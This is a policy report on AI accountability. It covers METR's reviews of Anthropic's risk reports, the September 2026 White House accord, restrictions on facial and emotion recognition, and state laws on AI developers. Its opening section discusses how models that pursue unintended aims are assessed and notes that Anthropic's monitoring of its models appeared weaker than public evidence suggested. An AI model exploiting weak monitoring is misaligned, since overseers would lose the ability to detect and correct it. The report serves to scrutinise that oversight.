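Wang and colleagues could see only what companies chose to publish, but Anthropic has let outsiders see more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. In May 2026, METR found that one of these reports did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

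In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They read the internal version of the report but had no other inside information, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

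Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scorecard based on published documents would not have shown this. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

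METR was already getting more access by then. Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

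The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it contained.

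The same project let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

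On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism may have hastened the declaration, but the timing alone can't establish that.

Before METR's new access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it, and quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant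 with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's later findings weaken the charge about independence, since an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish them, but they don't address the charge about authority. METR can find out what Anthropic decided and judge it, which meets two parts of the definition of accountability used here, but it cannot reverse a decision or impose a penalty. It also sees the evidence only as long as Anthropic allows it.

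### The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic's rivals have promised outside audits too. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump signed it together with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies agreed, among other steps, to:

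- put "robust internal controls" in place
- work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work
- set up a committee of the board of directors to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would appoint someone to oversee it. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

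The accord corrects one fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, the lack of any mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. It also resembles AI Now's 2018 recommendation that outside experts audit key systems, but AI Now wanted those experts to publish their results, while under the accord auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. According to NPR, the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before.

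Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist there, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to recently disclosed hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

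Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Brookings Institution, which published the article, receives donations from Google and Meta, two of the signatories. Before the accord, Wheeler had made a broader case against the administration's national AI policy framework, writing that "Power does not regulate itself" and that the rules should come from democratic institutions answerable to the public.

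METR's work at Anthropic supports part of Wheeler's objection. Anthropic invited scrutiny but still controlled how much of the evidence the public could read, and another signatory could choose an auditor with less access or less willingness to criticise. Whether the accord leads to anything firmer depends partly on the government. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time, but Trump had promised earlier on the day he announced the accord that the government would not limit AI development.

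## Facial recognition and the record of binding rules

Companies, cities, a US state and the European Union have all restricted facial recognition, so we can compare company promises with laws fairly directly. Whittaker and colleagues wanted national laws with clear limits, and thought communities should be able to reject the technology altogether. Part of their evidence came from a test of software that Amazon was selling to the police.

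### The test of Amazon's Rekognition

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to someone in the arrest photographs. The test cost $12.33, according to ACLU lawyer Jacob Snow in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018).

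Whittaker and colleagues misread the result when they give error rates of nearly 40% for non-white members of Congress and 5% for white members. Snow reported that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches and 20% of Congress. Those shares imply that Rekognition mismatched about 11 of 107 members of colour and 17 of 428 white members, or roughly 10% and 4%. The software was about two and a half times as likely to mismatch a member of colour, rather than the eight times implied by Whittaker and colleagues' figures. The 5% may be the rate for Congress as a whole, which Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* puts at just over 5%.

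Amazon objected to the confidence threshold the ACLU had used. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and returns only those above the threshold, which the ACLU left at the default of 80%. Amazon said it advised police to use 99%, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). The company reported no false matches when it ran its own version of the test with a collection of faces 30 times as large. Patrick Grother, who runs the US government's tests of facial recognition software, agreed in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) that the ACLU's threshold was wrong for the purpose. However, a stricter threshold also makes the software miss more of the people it should find.

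Amazon was probably right about the threshold setting, but nothing required the police to follow its advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the only publicly known police customer, told Gizmodo that it did not set or use a threshold. Its deputies saw five possible matches for each search and no confidence scores, according to a *Washington Post* investigation cited by Business Insider. Grother thought a low threshold was acceptable when investigators have time to check each candidate. Protection against a false match in Washington County therefore depended on how carefully deputies checked the candidates.

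### Company halts and public bans

In June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. The same month, Amazon barred police from using its product for a year, as Vanian reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (2020), and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it.

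Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU, 2021), and the service terms of AWS, its cloud division, still included the halt in May 2026. The halt has lasted longer than some laws. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and lifted the ban in 2022, and Virginia relaxed its restrictions on local police after a year.

Amazon's halt is narrower than it first appeared. It applies only when police departments compare faces in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of the terms include the words about criminal investigations only from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition to find things such as weapons and nudity in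 images. Amazon denied that this broke the moratorium, and the FBI would not say whether it could also use the face functions. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, a former employee alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the face-matching service to UK police, and Amazon denies the allegation.

IBM's promise also allowed some facial recognition work. In 2023 the company won a British government contract to build a biometrics system that includes face matching, and said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose.

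| Restriction | Start | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's withdrawal | 2020 | General-purpose facial recognition | Systems for a particular customer |
| Amazon's halt | 2020 | Face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations | Searches for missing persons; other kinds of agency |
| Microsoft's halt | 2020 | Sales to US police until a national law exists | Other customers |
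| San Francisco's ban | 2019 | City departments, including the police | Federal agencies and private businesses |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | 2008 | Private companies that collect face data | Government agencies |
| EU AI Act | 2025 | Live identification by police in public places | Listed exceptions; searches of recorded footage |

Police have also worked around some city bans. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which both ban facial recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

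Illinois's law did more to change what companies do. It requires a company to get someone's written consent before collecting a scan of their face, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its photo-tagging feature, and shut down the facial recognition system behind it in 2021. Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to most private customers throughout the United States. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* mention the law by name. Penalties under the law could also be out of proportion to the harm, because courts counted every scan as a separate violation. Illinois limited the damages in 2024.

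The EU AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. They generally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority. The Act permits searches of recorded footage under its rules for "high-risk" systems, but the EU has since postponed those rules.

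### What immigration officers use in 2026

None of the American restrictions prevented the federal government from greatly expanding its use of facial recognition. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people they encounter and search for a match. People cannot decline to be photographed, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years whether or not it finds a match, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The same source cites a February 2026 WIRED report that ICE had used the app 100,000 times. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

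A similar app lets local police scan faces on ICE's behalf. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that the app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, then shows the officer either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. Officers in a programme that includes about 1,300 police agencies probably have access to the app. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, says its methods are constitutional. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, has acknowledged that the department also used facial recognition on protesters.

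Amazon's halt could not have prevented this, because the technology comes from the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Illinois's law exempts government agencies, and a city cannot bind federal officers. The department once had its own limits on facial recognition, but WIRED found that it removed them before approving the app. Those limits were internal policy, so the department could drop them as easily as Google dropped its list of forbidden applications. Democratic senators have introduced a bill to bar immigration agencies from using the technology, Biometric Update's *Mobile Fortify* reports.

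### Affect recognition

Whittaker and colleagues objected to affect recognition partly because they doubted it could work. They traced the technology to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that emotions fall into a few universal categories, such as anger and fear, which anyone can read from the face. Other psychologists, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, had argued that the evidence did not support fixed categories, and that context and culture strongly affect how people express emotion. If they are right, a system trained to map expressions onto Ekman's categories will repeat his mistake however much data it has. Whittaker and colleagues also compared the technology to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features.

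Later research supports much, but not all, of this case. Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence and found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and that people also scowl for other reasons. Cowen and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found considerable regularity in the expressions that accompany events such as weddings and sports. Faces therefore carry some information about what is happening to people, but this falls far short of establishing what one job applicant feels, and even further short of detecting a hidden intention.

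Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble gives reasons close to AI Now's, including limited reliability and differences between cultures, and adds that employees and students have little power to refuse. But the Act lets police and border agencies use emotion recognition under its rules for high-risk systems. This is hard to justify if the technology is as unreliable as the preamble says, since a suspect may have more to lose from a wrong reading than an employee.

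Some companies had acted before the EU did. After a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, HireVue announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its job interview software. Microsoft said in 2022 that it would retire a tool that inferred emotions, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. These decisions are good evidence that companies sometimes restrict themselves, but they did not bind other vendors.

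### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires something close to what AI Now wanted. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent audit for bias each year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not require an employer to abandon a tool that scores badly.

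For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report could therefore mean that an employer had no such tool, considered its tool exempt or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which of these was the case.

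New York City did little to check whether companies were complying. In a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller criticised the responsible city department for relying on complaints, of which it had received two. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

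Local Law 144 carries penalties, but in practice outsiders could discover little more about a company's decisions than they could have under a voluntary code. Illinois's law worked better partly because people whose faces a company had scanned could sue without waiting for an agency to act.

### Advertising, secrecy and sector regulators

AI Now's recommendation on truth in advertising needed no new law, because the FTC can already act against deceptive claims. In 2024 the agency announced five cases against companies that it said had used AI to deceive customers. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. That December the FTC acted against IntelliVision for claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC can also act against unfair practices. It used that power in 2023 to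 reach a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

FTC enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's policy of reducing burdens on AI. But CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency is investigating possible consumer protection violations by Anthropic and OpenAI. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

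AI Now wanted vendors to waive trade secrecy voluntarily, and a court has since ordered some of that disclosure. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of robbery was entitled to information about the facial recognition system that had helped identify him, including its error rates. The ruling helps defendants in New Jersey if they learn that police used such a system.

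Legislators have mostly not followed AI Now's advice to regulate AI sector by sector. The EU AI Act is a general law that relies on technical standards, an approach AI Now had advised against. The EU cited delays in writing those standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Yet sector regulators would struggle with today's general-purpose models, which the same company may sell to hospitals, banks and armies. Someone also has to examine risks that arise before a model reaches any of these customers.

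### Laws on AI developers

American states have begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

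SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own promises by fining a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. The developer still writes the framework and can weaken it later, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Google's 2025 revision of its AI Principles would probably have been lawful under such a rule. Illinois's audits, which are still untested, should make it easier to tell whether companies follow their frameworks.

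SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrower than AI Now's recommendation. It covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. It does not give engineers the right to refuse military work, and it would not have protected most of the Google employees who protested against Maven or Project Nimbus.

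### Whether pledges displaced law

Facial recognition offers some support for the fear that pledges hold off legislation. Amazon said it hoped its one-year halt would give Congress time to write rules, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one year moratorium on police use*. Six years later, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on facial recognition. But it had not passed one before the halt either, and there is no evidence that legislators held back because of Amazon's promise.

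Companies have had a clearer influence on what laws contain. In 2020 Washington State passed a law that let police use facial recognition under certain conditions. Microsoft supported it, and its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. The ACLU had wanted a moratorium instead. SB 53 also built on the safety frameworks that leading developers were already publishing voluntarily. Both laws started from what the industry preferred, which made them easier to pass but may also have limited what they required.

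In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed going further, with legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

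Sacks has a point about some of the proposals. Anthropic already has METR evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring them would burden its rivals more. But a government veto over training and a mandatory wait would restrict Anthropic too, at a time when AI is speeding up its own research. The danger of capture also depends on details such as who chooses the evaluators and who decides what they may publish. Anthropic decided what METR could publish when it redacted METR's evidence in November, but a statute could give that decision to a regulator.
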